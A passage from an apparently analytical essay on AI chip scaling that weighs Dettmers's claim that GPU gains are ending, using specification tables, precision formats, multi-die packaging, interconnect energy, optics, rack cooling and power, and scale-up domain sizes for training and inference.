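| Power, W | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800–2,300 | n/a |
| Die area, mm² | 815 | 826 | 814 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | n/a |
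| Price | $13,000 | $13,000 | $26,000 | $37,000 | $42,000 | n/a | $4,100 |
| TFLOP/s per watt | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.7–2.2 | n/a |
| TFLOP/s per mm² | 0.15 | 0.38 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 | n/a |
| TFLOP/s per $1,000 | 10 | 24 | 38 | 67 | 59 | n/a | 220 |

The B200 provides about seven times as much 16-bit computing per dollar as the V100, and about five times as much per watt. The one-off features Dettmers lists cannot easily account for these gains, because the V100 already had 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory, and the table excludes gains from 8-bit and four-bit formats. The only remaining feature on his list is the copying unit, which Nvidia introduced with the H100.

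Dettmers's claim is nearly right for general-purpose computing on GPUs, which uses ordinary 32-bit arithmetic outside the tensor cores. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit performance to compare GPUs over time. By Nvidia's specifications, the V100 delivers 15.7 TFLOP/s in this format, the H100 67 and the B200 80. At the prices in the table, performance per dollar less than doubled between the V100 and the B200, and it fell by almost a fifth between the H100 and the B200. But AI training does almost all its work in the tensor cores, so the 16-bit row is a better measure of progress for training.

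Epoch AI weighted each chip by what buyers spent on it and found that performance per dollar has also grown, by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). It grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers shifted to Blackwell chips. The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't raise a chip's score.

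Even so, some of the growth comes from precision. The B300 is six times as fast in four-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, although the numbers are only four times shorter. Its price and score imply that Epoch AI rated it at its four-bit speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, it gives slightly less performance per dollar than the B200. Using its 16-bit speed would reduce the total increase between early 2023 and late 2025 from 2.5-fold to 2.1-fold.

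Chip prices also include profit. The TPU v6e appears to offer almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, but Google designs TPUs for its own use and pays little more than the manufacturing cost, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. The H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 without any change to the hardware. If competition reduces Nvidia's margin, performance per dollar could keep rising for a while even if chips stop improving.

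### Where the gains came from

Between the A100 and Rubin, the peak training speed of Nvidia's chips rose 112-fold, from 312 to 35,000 TFLOP/s, as the fastest training format shrank from 16 bits to four. This increase is the product of three factors: the change in silicon area per package, the change in 16-bit speed per square millimetre, and the extra speed from using a smaller format.

| | More silicon | More speed per area | Lower precision | Total |
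|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| H100 to B200 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| B200 to Rubin | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| A100 to Rubin | 1.9 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 112 |

Lower precision contributed more than anything else. This is the strongest part of Dettmers's argument, because number formats cannot keep halving in size. The B200 and Rubin both work in four bits, so the latest gain came from Nvidia giving four-bit arithmetic a larger share of Rubin's circuits.

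The gain in speed per area was nearly as large, and more than half of it came in a single generation, from the A100 to the H100. Transistors became about 1.5 times as dense and the clock about 1.3 times as fast. The remaining factor of roughly 1.65 came mainly from larger tensor cores, which give more of the chip to matrix arithmetic. Transistor density can keep rising for some time, but the gain from enlarging tensor cores is limited by the area of the chip. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction in its hardware database, where raw operations per second grew by around 20% a year and tensor cores and smaller number formats provided the rest of the improvement.

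Headline comparisons often combine these effects. Epoch AI reports that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2016. When both chips use 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 does only about eight times as much per dollar.

Energy efficiency has improved less than speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, neither the B300 nor Rubin is clearly more efficient than the B200. Hennessy notes that for GPUs in general, FLOP/s are the easiest thing to increase, while FLOP/s per watt lag behind.

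Memory has kept up with arithmetic better than one would expect from Dettmers's argument. From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose 32-fold and memory bandwidth 24-fold. Lower precision also reduces memory traffic, since a four-bit number needs a quarter as much as a 16-bit one. An H100 has to use each 16-bit number about 590 times to stay busy, and Rubin has to use each four-bit number about 800 times. The gap is wider for Google's TPUs. Between the second and seventh generations, arithmetic became 50 times as fast and memory only 12 times as fast, according to Hennessy's figures.

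### Why chips now have several dies

The V100, A100 and H100 are almost the same size because a much larger chip can't be printed in one piece. A lithography machine projects a chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer, and the largest area it can expose at once is 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm². Each of these chips takes up about 95% of that area. The newest machines, which print finer details, can expose only half of the 858 mm² at once.

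Larger dies are also more likely to have defects. A common approximation for the share of defect-free dies is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 44% of dies the size of an H100 would have no defects, compared with 67% of dies half as large. Manufacturers include spare circuits so that they can still use dies with defects. The H100 has 144 blocks of processing circuits, and Nvidia sells it with 132 of them switched on.

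Nvidia gets past the size limit by putting two dies in one package. In Blackwell, the link between them carries 10 TB/s, more than the package's total memory bandwidth, so that software can treat the pair as a single GPU. The dies and their memory sit on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, can print this base in several overlapping exposures. In 2025 it announced plans to make bases about 9.5 times the size of the exposure limit in 2027.

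A second die costs roughly as much to make as the first and uses about as much power. Joining them therefore does little for performance per dollar or per watt, except that fewer signals have to travel the much longer distance between packages. Stacking dies would shorten the distances further and address the problem Dettmers starts from. Manufacturers already stack memory. For processors, Hennessy lists cooling, connection density and manufacturing yield as the obstacles. Cooling is particularly hard because the dies in the middle of a stack have no exposed surface.

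### What stands in the way below four bits

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a few digits of precision. The usual 16-bit format for training has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. A four-bit number has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the digits, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

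Four-bit numbers are usable only because they share a scale. In Nvidia's format, every 16 values share an 8-bit multiplier, so each number effectively takes 4.5 bits. One unusually large value in the group raises the multiplier, which causes small values in the group to round to zero.

Training needs more numerical precision than running a finished model because it depends on small corrections to the weights. If a weight is 1 and the correction is 0.001, the correction is lost in the 16-bit format, where the next number above 1 is 1.0078 and the result rounds back to 1. Over thousands of steps, such corrections could have added up to an important change. Developers therefore keep a more precise copy of the weights, usually in 32 bits, and convert it to the smaller format for the multiplications. They also add up the products in higher precision and may leave the most sensitive layers in 16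 bits. They can also round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average.

Training in 4-bit arithmetic works with such measures, at least at moderate scale. In 2025 Nvidia reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, with accuracy close to that of an 8-bit run. So when Dettmers wrote, large developers had not yet taken much advantage of the last feature on his list.

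A three-bit number can take at most eight values, and a two-bit number at most four. Rounding errors grow quickly as the number of bits falls, while the savings shrink because the shared multipliers, the additions and the second copy of the weights do not get smaller. Researchers at Microsoft have trained models whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1, but the data passing between layers stayed at 8 bits. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision doubles the speed, so even if two-bit training worked perfectly, it would be only about twice as fast as four-bit training.

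Dettmers cites his own research as evidence that the formats are already optimal. That research found that about four bits of precision gives the most accurate model for a given amount of memory when the model is running. It did not test training, but training is if anything less tolerant of rounding, so he is probably right that lowering precision further would bring little improvement.

### The year since

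By the end of November 2026, almost a year after Dettmers's essay, the earlier of his two deadlines for scaling was about to pass and the later one was a year away. The evidence from the chips is mixed. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic at about the same efficiency, a modest gain for two years, but its memory bandwidth is 2.75 times as high. It is unclear whether Rubin is better value, because Nvidia has not published a price and Epoch AI's series on performance per dollar ends with 2025.

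Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That growth reflects both more chips and more powerful ones, so it does not by itself show how much each chip improved. Capacity for serving AI agents is more informative. It grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The index behind this comparison accounts for memory and communication between chips, which Dettmers considers the real bottleneck. These evidently improved faster than arithmetic did, partly through connecting more chips with fast links inside a rack. This fits his view that racks could still bring gains in 2026, but it does not yet show whether the gains will end in 2027.

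Google's chips are improving too. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, shipped 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled. This means the average chip shipped was about 20% more powerful, as newer models made up more of the total.

Hennessy takes a position between Dettmers and Fu. He thinks the first decade of AI-specific chips is nearly over and that the "easy gains" are "largely harvested". But he sees this as a reason to develop new algorithms, models and architectures together with better manufacturing, and he asks whether another kind of model might suit general intelligence better than today's neural networks. The two tables support his description better than the claim of a peak in 2018. Chips are still improving, but more of each new generation's advantage comes from extra silicon and power, and from number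 formats that cannot shrink much further.

### From hardware to general AI

If Dettmers is right about all the hardware, computing will stop getting cheaper, but developers could still buy more of it. A company that tripled its budget each year would still triple its computing power. His limit of one or two years therefore depends on how long investors will keep paying and suppliers can keep delivering, and he doesn't estimate either.

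Dettmers also does not say how much more computing AGI would need. If steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, progress becomes slower and more expensive as resources run short. Whether it stops before or after AI reaches human ability depends on how much further AI has to go, which cannot be determined from diminishing returns alone. The same reasoning is a stronger argument against a rapid, self-reinforcing rise to superintelligence. Dettmers is right that cleverness alone would not produce new memory chips and factories, so an AI that designs better AI would still have to wait for them.

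His comparison with biology is weaker. He argues that human brains cannot get bigger because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply two larger brains, and that digital computing is close to a similar limit. But digestion does not limit a data centre, which can draw a gigawatt. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thinking is physically possible at that power, though it may well be out of reach for present chips and algorithms.

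Better algorithms could also make up for stagnant hardware. Dettmers doubts this because he considers the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, close to the physical optimum. Yet he also warns that software advances could overtake the gains from scaling and turn expensive data centres into a liability. He cites the small Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which in his view reach frontier performance without great resources. If research can still produce gains that large, AI could keep improving even if GPUs stopped doing so.

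Much of Dettmers's conclusion depends on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. He expects robots to have little effect because real-world training data costs too much and factories have already automated the profitable tasks. That argument doesn't depend on how fast GPUs improve. Someone who defines AGI as a system that does the work people do at a computer could accept everything he says about chips and robots and still expect AGI to arrive.

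Fu does not establish that AGI will arrive either. Better utilisation and bigger clusters give developers more computing power, but he too leaves open how much they need. The two largely agree on how useful present systems are. In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 episode of The MAD Podcast, Fu said AI agents could already help write GPU kernels, some of the hardest programming work he knows, and Dettmers urged listeners to use agents or be left behind.

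## How many chips can be joined into one fast machine?

The biggest gain from better racks so far has come from enlarging the scale-up domain, the group of chips that share the fastest links. Nvidia's domains grew from eight GPUs with the H100 to 72 with Blackwell. Larger domains send more data over longer links, which use more energy per bit.

### The energy cost of distance

A link's power is its bandwidth multiplied by its energy per bit. At 10 terabits a second, a link uses 50 W if each bit takes 5 picojoules and 200 W if each takes 20.

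A wire across a large die is about 25 mm long. At 0.2 picofarads per millimetre and 0.7 V, charging it takes about 2.5 pJ. With random data, only one bit in four switches the wire from 0 to 1 and requires charging it, so the average is about 0.6 pJ per bit, which matches the figure Ho and colleagues collected. A metre of such wire would take about 25 pJ per bit.

Longer links avoid much of this by sending pulses that travel along the wire, so the sender doesn't have to charge the wire's whole length. Circuits called SerDes do this, combining signals from many slow wires into a few fast lanes. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) breaks down the energy they use per bit. Combining the signals takes about 0.25 pJ, and encoding two bits in each pulse, as one of four voltage levels, takes another 0.25 pJ. Correcting distortion takes about 0.5 pJ if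 the signal goes only to the edge of the circuit board, and about 4 pJ more if it then crosses a metre of cable.

The table combines these figures with the bandwidths of Nvidia's Rubin, most of which come from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026). Each bandwidth is the total for both directions. The value for two dies in a package is from Blackwell, and the delays are rough figures for recent GPUs.

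| Link | Length | Energy per bit | Bandwidth per GPU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across a die | 25 mm | 0.6 pJ | n/a | 0.1 µs, through the cache |
| Between dies in a package | a few mm | 0.25–0.5 pJ | 10 TB/s | n/a |
| To HBM | about 1 cm | 4–5 pJ | 22 TB/s | 0.3–0.5 µs |
| Across a board, to the CPU | 10–30 cm | about 1 pJ | 1.8 TB/s | under 1 µs |
| Across a rack, copper | about 1 m | 5 pJ | 3.6 TB/s | about 1 µs |
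| Between racks, optics | up to 500 m | 12–20 pJ | 0.4 TB/s | several µs |

The link to HBM is short, but its energy per bit includes reading the memory cells. At 22 TB/s, or 176 Tb/s, Rubin's memory would use 700 to 880 W, or 30% to 38% of the 2.3 kW that the chip reportedly draws, though its newer memory may need somewhat less energy per bit. The links to other GPUs use far less. Each GPU sends 14.4 Tb/s, and every bit crosses two links, into and out of a switch, which together use 10 pJ. At full speed, 72 GPUs would therefore use 72 × 14.4 Tb/s × 10 pJ, or 10.4 kW, for these links, about 5% of the rack's maximum power of 227 kW.

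Signals in copper or fibre take about 5 nanoseconds to travel one metre, so distance accounts for about 1% of the delay across a rack. Switches, error correction and the chips' own memory systems cause the rest, and better engineering can reduce that part.

Researchers at Ohio State University argue that accelerators are still speeding up faster than the links between them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026). That is true if one counts the gains from lower precision, but in 16-bit arithmetic the links have kept up. The H100 can send 450 GB a second to its neighbours, according to *Chip Specifications*, a table compiled by the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis. It can therefore do about 2,200 16-bit operations in the time it takes to send one byte, and the ratio for Rubin is almost the same. Both chips also have nine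 times as much bandwidth over these fast links as over the wider network.

### Why copper reaches only about a metre

A copper wire weakens fast signals more than slow ones. At high frequencies the current flows only near the surface of the wire, in a layer about 0.3 micrometres deep at 50 gigahertz, so resistance rises with the square root of the frequency. The insulation also absorbs energy, roughly in proportion to the frequency. Doubling the data rate therefore multiplies the loss per metre, measured in decibels (dB), by 1.4 to 2.

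Every 10 dB of loss cuts a signal's power to a tenth. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) cites a receiver from the chip-design company Synopsys that works with up to 40 dB of loss at 224 gigabits a second (Gb/s), so it can read a signal with one ten-thousandth of its original power. If the loss per metre doubles, the signal reaches that limit after half the distance. In line with this, the passive copper cables that Ethernet standards provide for have become shorter as data rates have risen, from about 3 m at 50 Gb/s per lane to 2 m at 100 Gb/s and 1 m at 200 Gb/s.

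Designers extend links by correcting the signal's distortion electronically rather than by strengthening the signal, because the signal power needed rises exponentially with length. *3D Electronic-Photonic Heterogenous Interconnect Platforms Enabling Energy-Efficient Scalable Architectures* (2025) lists 27 femtojoules per bit for each decibel of correction, or about 1.1 picojoules (pJ) per bit for 40 dB. Recovering the signal's timing takes another 1.9 pJ per bit, regardless of the link's length.

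Physics sets how quickly copper weakens a signal, but the one-metre reach also depends on how many wires a designer is willing to use. In a GB300 rack, each GPU sends and receives 7.2 Tb/s, which takes 36 lanes in each direction at 200 Gb/s. With one pair of wires per lane, each GPU needs 72 pairs, and the rack's 72 GPUs need 5,184. Halving the speed of each lane would roughly double the reach, but the rack would need more than 10,000 pairs. Nvidia puts the switches in the middle of the rack so that no compute tray is much more than a metre away.

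### Moving the optics into the package

In an optical link, a modulator encodes the data on a laser beam, the light travels through a fibre, and a detector at the other end turns it back into an electrical signal. Fibre loses so little light that sending data 100 m takes hardly more energy than sending it 1 m. The energy goes into converting the signal at each end. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026) describes a modulator from Hewlett Packard Labs that needs only femtojoules per bit to switch. But the link also needs power for a laser, timing circuits and an electrical connection from the chip to the optics, and each coupling between chip and fibre may lose half the light.

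Most data centres use pluggable optical modules at the front of a tray. The electrical signal has to cross the circuit board to reach them, which is hard at 200 Gb/s. Manufacturers are therefore moving the optics to within millimetres of the chip, an approach called co-packaged optics. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* compares three designs. The last column applies the paper's totals to the links of a 72-GPU Rubin rack, which use 10.4 kW with copper.

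| Position of the optics | pJ per bit inside the package | pJ per bit outside | Total | Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluggable module | 5 | 8 | 13 | 27 kW |
| Beside the chip | 9.7 | 2.3 | 12 | 25 kW |
| Beneath the chip | 3.2 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 9 kW |

Moving the optics beside the chip saves little energy in this comparison because the paper assumes the same 5 pJ circuits that can drive a metre of copper, even though the signal now travels only millimetres. The third design, Lightmatter's Passage, needs only short-range circuits at 2 pJ. Lightmatter engineers wrote the comparison and added up published figures for separate components, so the result still needs to be confirmed on a complete system.

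If the third design performs as claimed, optics would use no more power than copper and would also reach other racks. Older optics used much more power than copper. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that optical links would have added 20 kW to the company's first 72-GPU rack, which works out at about 19 pJ per bit. Co-packaging adds heat to a package that is already hard to cool. It also makes repairs harder, because technicians can replace a faulty pluggable module in minutes but cannot replace optics built into a GPU. Some designs keep the laser outside the package, since lasers fail more often than the other parts.

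### The main designs

The table compares the largest scale-up designs at the end of November 2026. Bandwidth counts both directions, and the power figures are approximate.

| Design | Status | Chips | TB/s per chip | Power | Topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | shipping | 72 | 1.8 | 140 kW | one layer of switches, copper |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | shipping | 72 | 3.6 | up to 227 kW | one layer of switches, copper |
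| Nvidia Kyber | announced for 2027, reportedly delayed to 2028 | 144 | n/a | 600 kW | switches, circuit-board midplane |
| Google TPU7x pod | in use | 9,216 | 1.2 | 10 MW | 3D torus, copper and optics |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | shipping | 384 | 0.8 | 560 kW | two layers of switches, optics |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | announced for late 2026 | 8,192 | 2.0 | n/a | switches, optics |
| Huawei Atlas 960 | announced for late 2027 | 15,488 | 2.2 | n/a | switches, optics |
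| Cerebras WSE-3 | shipping | 1 wafer | n/a | 23 kW | 2D mesh on the wafer |

Nvidia also sells a 40-rack "POD", which it describes as one supercomputer with 1,152 Rubin GPUs, but each scale-up domain still has 72 GPUs. The company planned to double the size of the domain with Kyber, a rack for its Rubin Ultra chips. The rack replaces the cables with a midplane, a large circuit board that the trays plug into from both sides. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that problems with the midplane had delayed Kyber to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia had also prepared a stopgap that joined two 72-GPU racks, called NVL72×2 in *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (ServerNews, 2026), but dropped it after customers objected. Huang later insisted that the company's roadmap was intact, but *Nvidia's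 Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) notes that he did not address the reported delay.

A Google pod has over a hundred times as many chips as an Nvidia rack, but connects them differently. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that Google used 8,192 TPUs in an 8 × 32 × 32 grid for that industry benchmark. Each chip links directly to six neighbours, and the links wrap around at the edges of the grid, making it a torus. This layout works well for all-reduce, because the chips can pass partial sums from neighbour to neighbour, but much less well for all-to-all traffic, because most messages have to pass through many chips.

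Each TPU7x can send 100 GB a second to each neighbour, or 600 GB a second in total. Dividing the grid in half across one of its long sides cuts 512 links, which together carry 51 TB a second in each direction, or 12.5 GB a second for each of the 4,096 chips in one half. In an all-to-all exchange, half of each chip's traffic has to cross these links, so a chip can send at most 25 GB a second, 4% of its total bandwidth. In a cube of 64 chips, the limit by the same calculation is 200 GB a second. Developers who train mixture-of-experts models on TPUs therefore have good reason to keep each group of experts within a small part of the pod. By comparison, a GPU in an Nvidia rack can send its full 1.8 TB a second to any mix of the other 71 GPUs.

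Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by joining more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, using nearly 7,000 optical modules. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system was 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack in 16-bit arithmetic and used about four times the power. An all-optical domain larger than a rack was thus already on sale in 2025, to customers who could not easily buy Nvidia's chips. But a larger domain does not solve an overall shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

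AMD had no comparable system in use. Its largest entry in MLPerf had 128 chips, and its Helios racks were still to come.

Cerebras avoids links between packages by leaving the silicon wafer in one piece. According to youngju.dev (2026), a developer's blog, its WSE-3 chip measures 46,225 mm² and has 900,000 small cores, 44 GB of memory and 21 petabytes a second of memory bandwidth, nearly a thousand times Rubin's. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a wafer this size would have about 46 defects, so Cerebras includes spare cores and routes data around the faulty ones.

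The wafer's weakness is its small memory. A single Rubin package has 288 GB. *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing*, a newsletter article by sgopaluni, gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model, whose 140 GB of weights don't fit on the wafer. Cerebras says it serves models of this size by dividing the layers among about four wafers, which brings back links between chips. It streams weights in from outside the wafer for training, though the newsletter describes it as doing so while the model answers users. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack has a similar tradeoff. Its 256 chips together have about 20 PB a second of memory bandwidth, but only 128 GB of fast memory.

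The WSE-3 is already the largest square chip that fits on a standard 300 mm wafer. Larger wafers are physically possible, but the industry would have to replace most of its equipment to make them.

### What one rack can hold

Fitting more chips into the same rack space allows shorter cables but produces more heat. Rubin gives off 2.3 kW over 1,600 mm² of silicon, or up to 144 W per square centimetre, although some of that comes from the memory beside the main dies. A kitchen hotplate gives off about 8 W per square centimetre. The chip's temperature is the coolant's temperature plus the chip's power times the thermal resistance between the two. Nvidia designed its Rubin racks for water at up to 45 °C. If the chip can run at 85 °C, it can be 40 degrees hotter than the water, so removing 2,300 W requires a thermal resistance of no more than 0.017 degrees per watt. Colder water would allow more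 power per chip, but chilling it takes electricity.

The flow of coolant follows from its heat capacity:

flow = power ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise)

Warming one kilogram of water by one degree takes 4,180 J. If water warms by 10 degrees while passing through a 227 kW rack, the rack needs 227,000 ÷ (4,180 × 10) = 5.4 kg of water a second, or about 330 litres a minute. Removing the same heat with air would take 19 cubic metres a second. That air would have to pass through the front of the rack at about 50 km/h, which is why designers have abandoned air cooling for racks like these. Kyber's 600 kW would need about 860 litres of water a minute. Wider pipes and stronger pumps can supply that, so for now the limits on flow are cost and space.

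Racks that use more power are harder to supply, because at a fixed voltage the current rises with the power. Present racks distribute power at about 54 V, so 227 kW takes 4,200 amperes and 600 kW would take 11,000. The heat lost in a conductor is the current squared times the resistance. At 800 V, 600 kW takes only 750 amperes and loses about 220 times less heat in the same conductor. Nvidia has calculated that a one-megawatt rack at 54 V would need up to 200 kg of copper just to distribute the power. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) reports that the company demonstrated an 800 V system in its laboratory in July 2026.

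Delivering power over the last few centimetres is even harder, because the transistors need less than 1 V. Rubin draws nearly 2,900 amperes at 0.8 V. At that current, a resistance of ten millionths of an ohm would waste about 80 W, so the final voltage converters must be right next to the chip, where they take up space that memory and data links also need.

Nvidia's first 72-GPU rack weighed about 1.4 tonnes and put a load of nearly two tonnes on each square metre of floor it covered. Many older data centres have raised floors that cannot carry that load, so their owners have to reinforce the floor or build elsewhere.

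Repairs also become more disruptive as a domain grows. If each GPU is out of service 1% of the time, all 72 GPUs in a rack work at once only 48% of the time. A job that needs just 16 of the 18 compute trays, or 64 GPUs, could run about 97% of the time, assuming that one faulty GPU takes its whole tray out of service. Consistent with this, Nvidia used 64 GPUs per rack in its MLPerf runs with 10,240 GB300s (160 racks) and 1,024 Rubins (16 racks). The spare trays may be partly a side effect of choosing a power of two, which makes the work easier to divide. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that Rubin's trays, which have no internal cables, would make repairs easier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* (2026).

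### Inference gains more than training

Epoch AI created its Inference Performance Index to compare chips for inference, which means running a finished model for users. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presented the index on 9 November. The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when it runs AI agents. Each request comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier text that the system has already processed and stored, plus about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

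On this index, one GB300 counts as eight H200s. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, and it comes in servers of eight. Compared with an H200, the GB300 has only about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed, twice the memory and 1.7 times the memory bandwidth. The rest of its advantage must come from four-bit arithmetic, faster links and the larger domain.

A model's weights take up memory that could otherwise hold users' conversations, and a larger domain spreads the weights over more chips. NVIDIA gives the size of Kimi K3, a large open model, as 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 TB in four-bit format. That is too large for one server of eight H200s, and spreading it over two leaves 53 GB per GPU for conversations. A domain of 72 GB300s leaves 269 GB per GPU, five times as much. A domain of eight GB300s would leave 113 GB. The larger domain therefore increases the free memory per GPU by a factor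 of 2.4, slightly more than the increase from each chip's larger memory.

A larger domain can also generate tokens faster. To produce the next token for a large batch of users, the GPUs have to read nearly all the experts from memory. Eight GB300s would each read 175 GB, which takes 22 milliseconds and limits each user to about 46 tokens a second. With 72 GB300s, each reads 19 GB in 2.4 milliseconds, and the limit rises to about 410 tokens a second. Each expert also serves users from the whole domain, so each read helps produce tokens for more users.

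This explains some of the large gains in published tests. SemiAnalysis measured Nvidia's GB200 rack at up to 55 times the performance of the H100 at 75 tokens a second per user. A small system can barely reach that speed with a large model, so almost any faster system beats it by a huge factor. Nvidia reports up to 30 times as much output per megawatt for Rubin as for GB300 at 160 tokens a second. Both have 72 GPUs per domain, and Rubin scores only 2.2 times as high as the GB300 on the index. The index is a better guide to the typical gain, but it also describes potential performance. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output.

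The jump to 72 GPUs may also have been a one-off. By mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents but only half of its peak computing speed. Epoch AI expects that capacity to grow more slowly because the next step, from GB300 to Rubin, is much smaller than the last.

Training needs the domain mainly for tensor and expert parallelism. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and uses 37 billion parameters per token, so the forward pass takes about 1.2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token in each layer. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does this calculation in 1.2 microseconds. The model sends each token to eight experts as a list of 7,168 numbers. At one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, that is up to 172 kilobytes. The fast links of a GB300 transfer this data in 0.2 microseconds, but a 100 GB/s network link takes 1.7 microseconds. The GPU can calculate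 while data is moving, so the transfer over the fast links need not delay it, but the transfer over the network link takes longer than the calculation and leaves the GPU waiting.

Once a domain holds a whole group of experts, however, making it larger helps training much less. The chips outside it then mainly exchange gradients, which they share only once per step. Nvidia trained a two-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GB300s, at least 170 racks, and kept 98.2% of the speed per GPU it had on 4,096, according to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026). The software sends the weights for each matrix multiplication while the GPUs are still working on another. Nvidia reported this result for its own model, but it would hardly be possible if training needed the fastest links among all the chips.

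In the same tests, speed per GPU on 512 GPUs fell by 30% when the length of each text rose from 8,000 to a million tokens. Some of that loss probably comes from dividing each text among chips in different racks, and a larger domain would reduce that part.

Training now also includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts often takes more computing time than updating the weights, so developers who train this way benefit from large domains almost as much as those who serve users. MLPerf added a reinforcement learning test in its November 2026 round.

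### What a larger domain would cost

A domain could physically contain more than 72 chips. The number 72 comes from the reach of copper and the number of ports on Nvidia's switches, since each switch chip has 72 ports and every GPU connects to every switch. With a second layer of the same switches, up to 72 × 72 ÷ 2 = 2,592 GPUs could communicate at full speed. They would fill 36 racks, close enough together that the fibres would add only a fraction of a microsecond of delay.

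Connecting racks would add modestly to power use. A message between racks would cross two copper links at 5 pJ per bit and two optical links at 13 pJ per bit, using 36 pJ per bit compared with 10 pJ inside a rack. At 14.4 Tb/s per GPU, the difference is about 370 W, or 12% of the 3.2 kW that each GPU accounts for in a Rubin rack. With optics at 4.3 pJ per bit, the increase would be 4%.

Price is a bigger obstacle. Each GPU would need 18 optical modules of 1.6 Tb/s, nine at each end of its share of the links between the two layers. If each module costs $1,000, they add $18,000 per GPU, more than 40% of the price of a B300, not counting any additional switches.

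Joining thousands of chips would bring buyers little benefit with present models. Spreading Kimi K3 over 2,592 GPUs instead of 72 would raise the memory left for conversations by 7%, from 269 GB to 287 GB per GPU. Users could in theory get their answers faster, because each GPU would have fewer weights to read. But at very high speeds, delay matters more than bandwidth, as SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explains, and the delay in reading memory has not improved from one generation of GPUs to the next. A domain of thousands of chips would make more sense if models were many times larger than Kimi K3, or if optical links became much cheaper.

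## How much is lost when more chips are added?

Most chips added to a training run sit outside any single scale-up domain and communicate over the slower network. Developers can use the extra chips in two ways. In weak scaling, each chip keeps the same amount of work, so the batch grows with the number of chips. In strong scaling, the batch stays the same size and each chip gets a smaller share of it. Weak scaling demands less of the hardware, but larger batches help training only up to a point, which limits how large a run can get. Strong scaling shortens each step, so the same run finishes sooner.

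In both cases, useful work per chip tends to fall. Communication adds time only when it takes longer than the calculation it overlaps with. The arithmetic units then sit idle until the extra, or "exposed", communication finishes.

Waiting chips still draw power. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) explains that communication software typically keeps part of each GPU repeatedly checking whether data has arrived. A GPU can therefore look busy while it does little useful arithmetic. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) warns of a similar problem when memory is the bottleneck, and restricts its power model to work limited by arithmetic.

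### Tests on up to 2,048 GPUs

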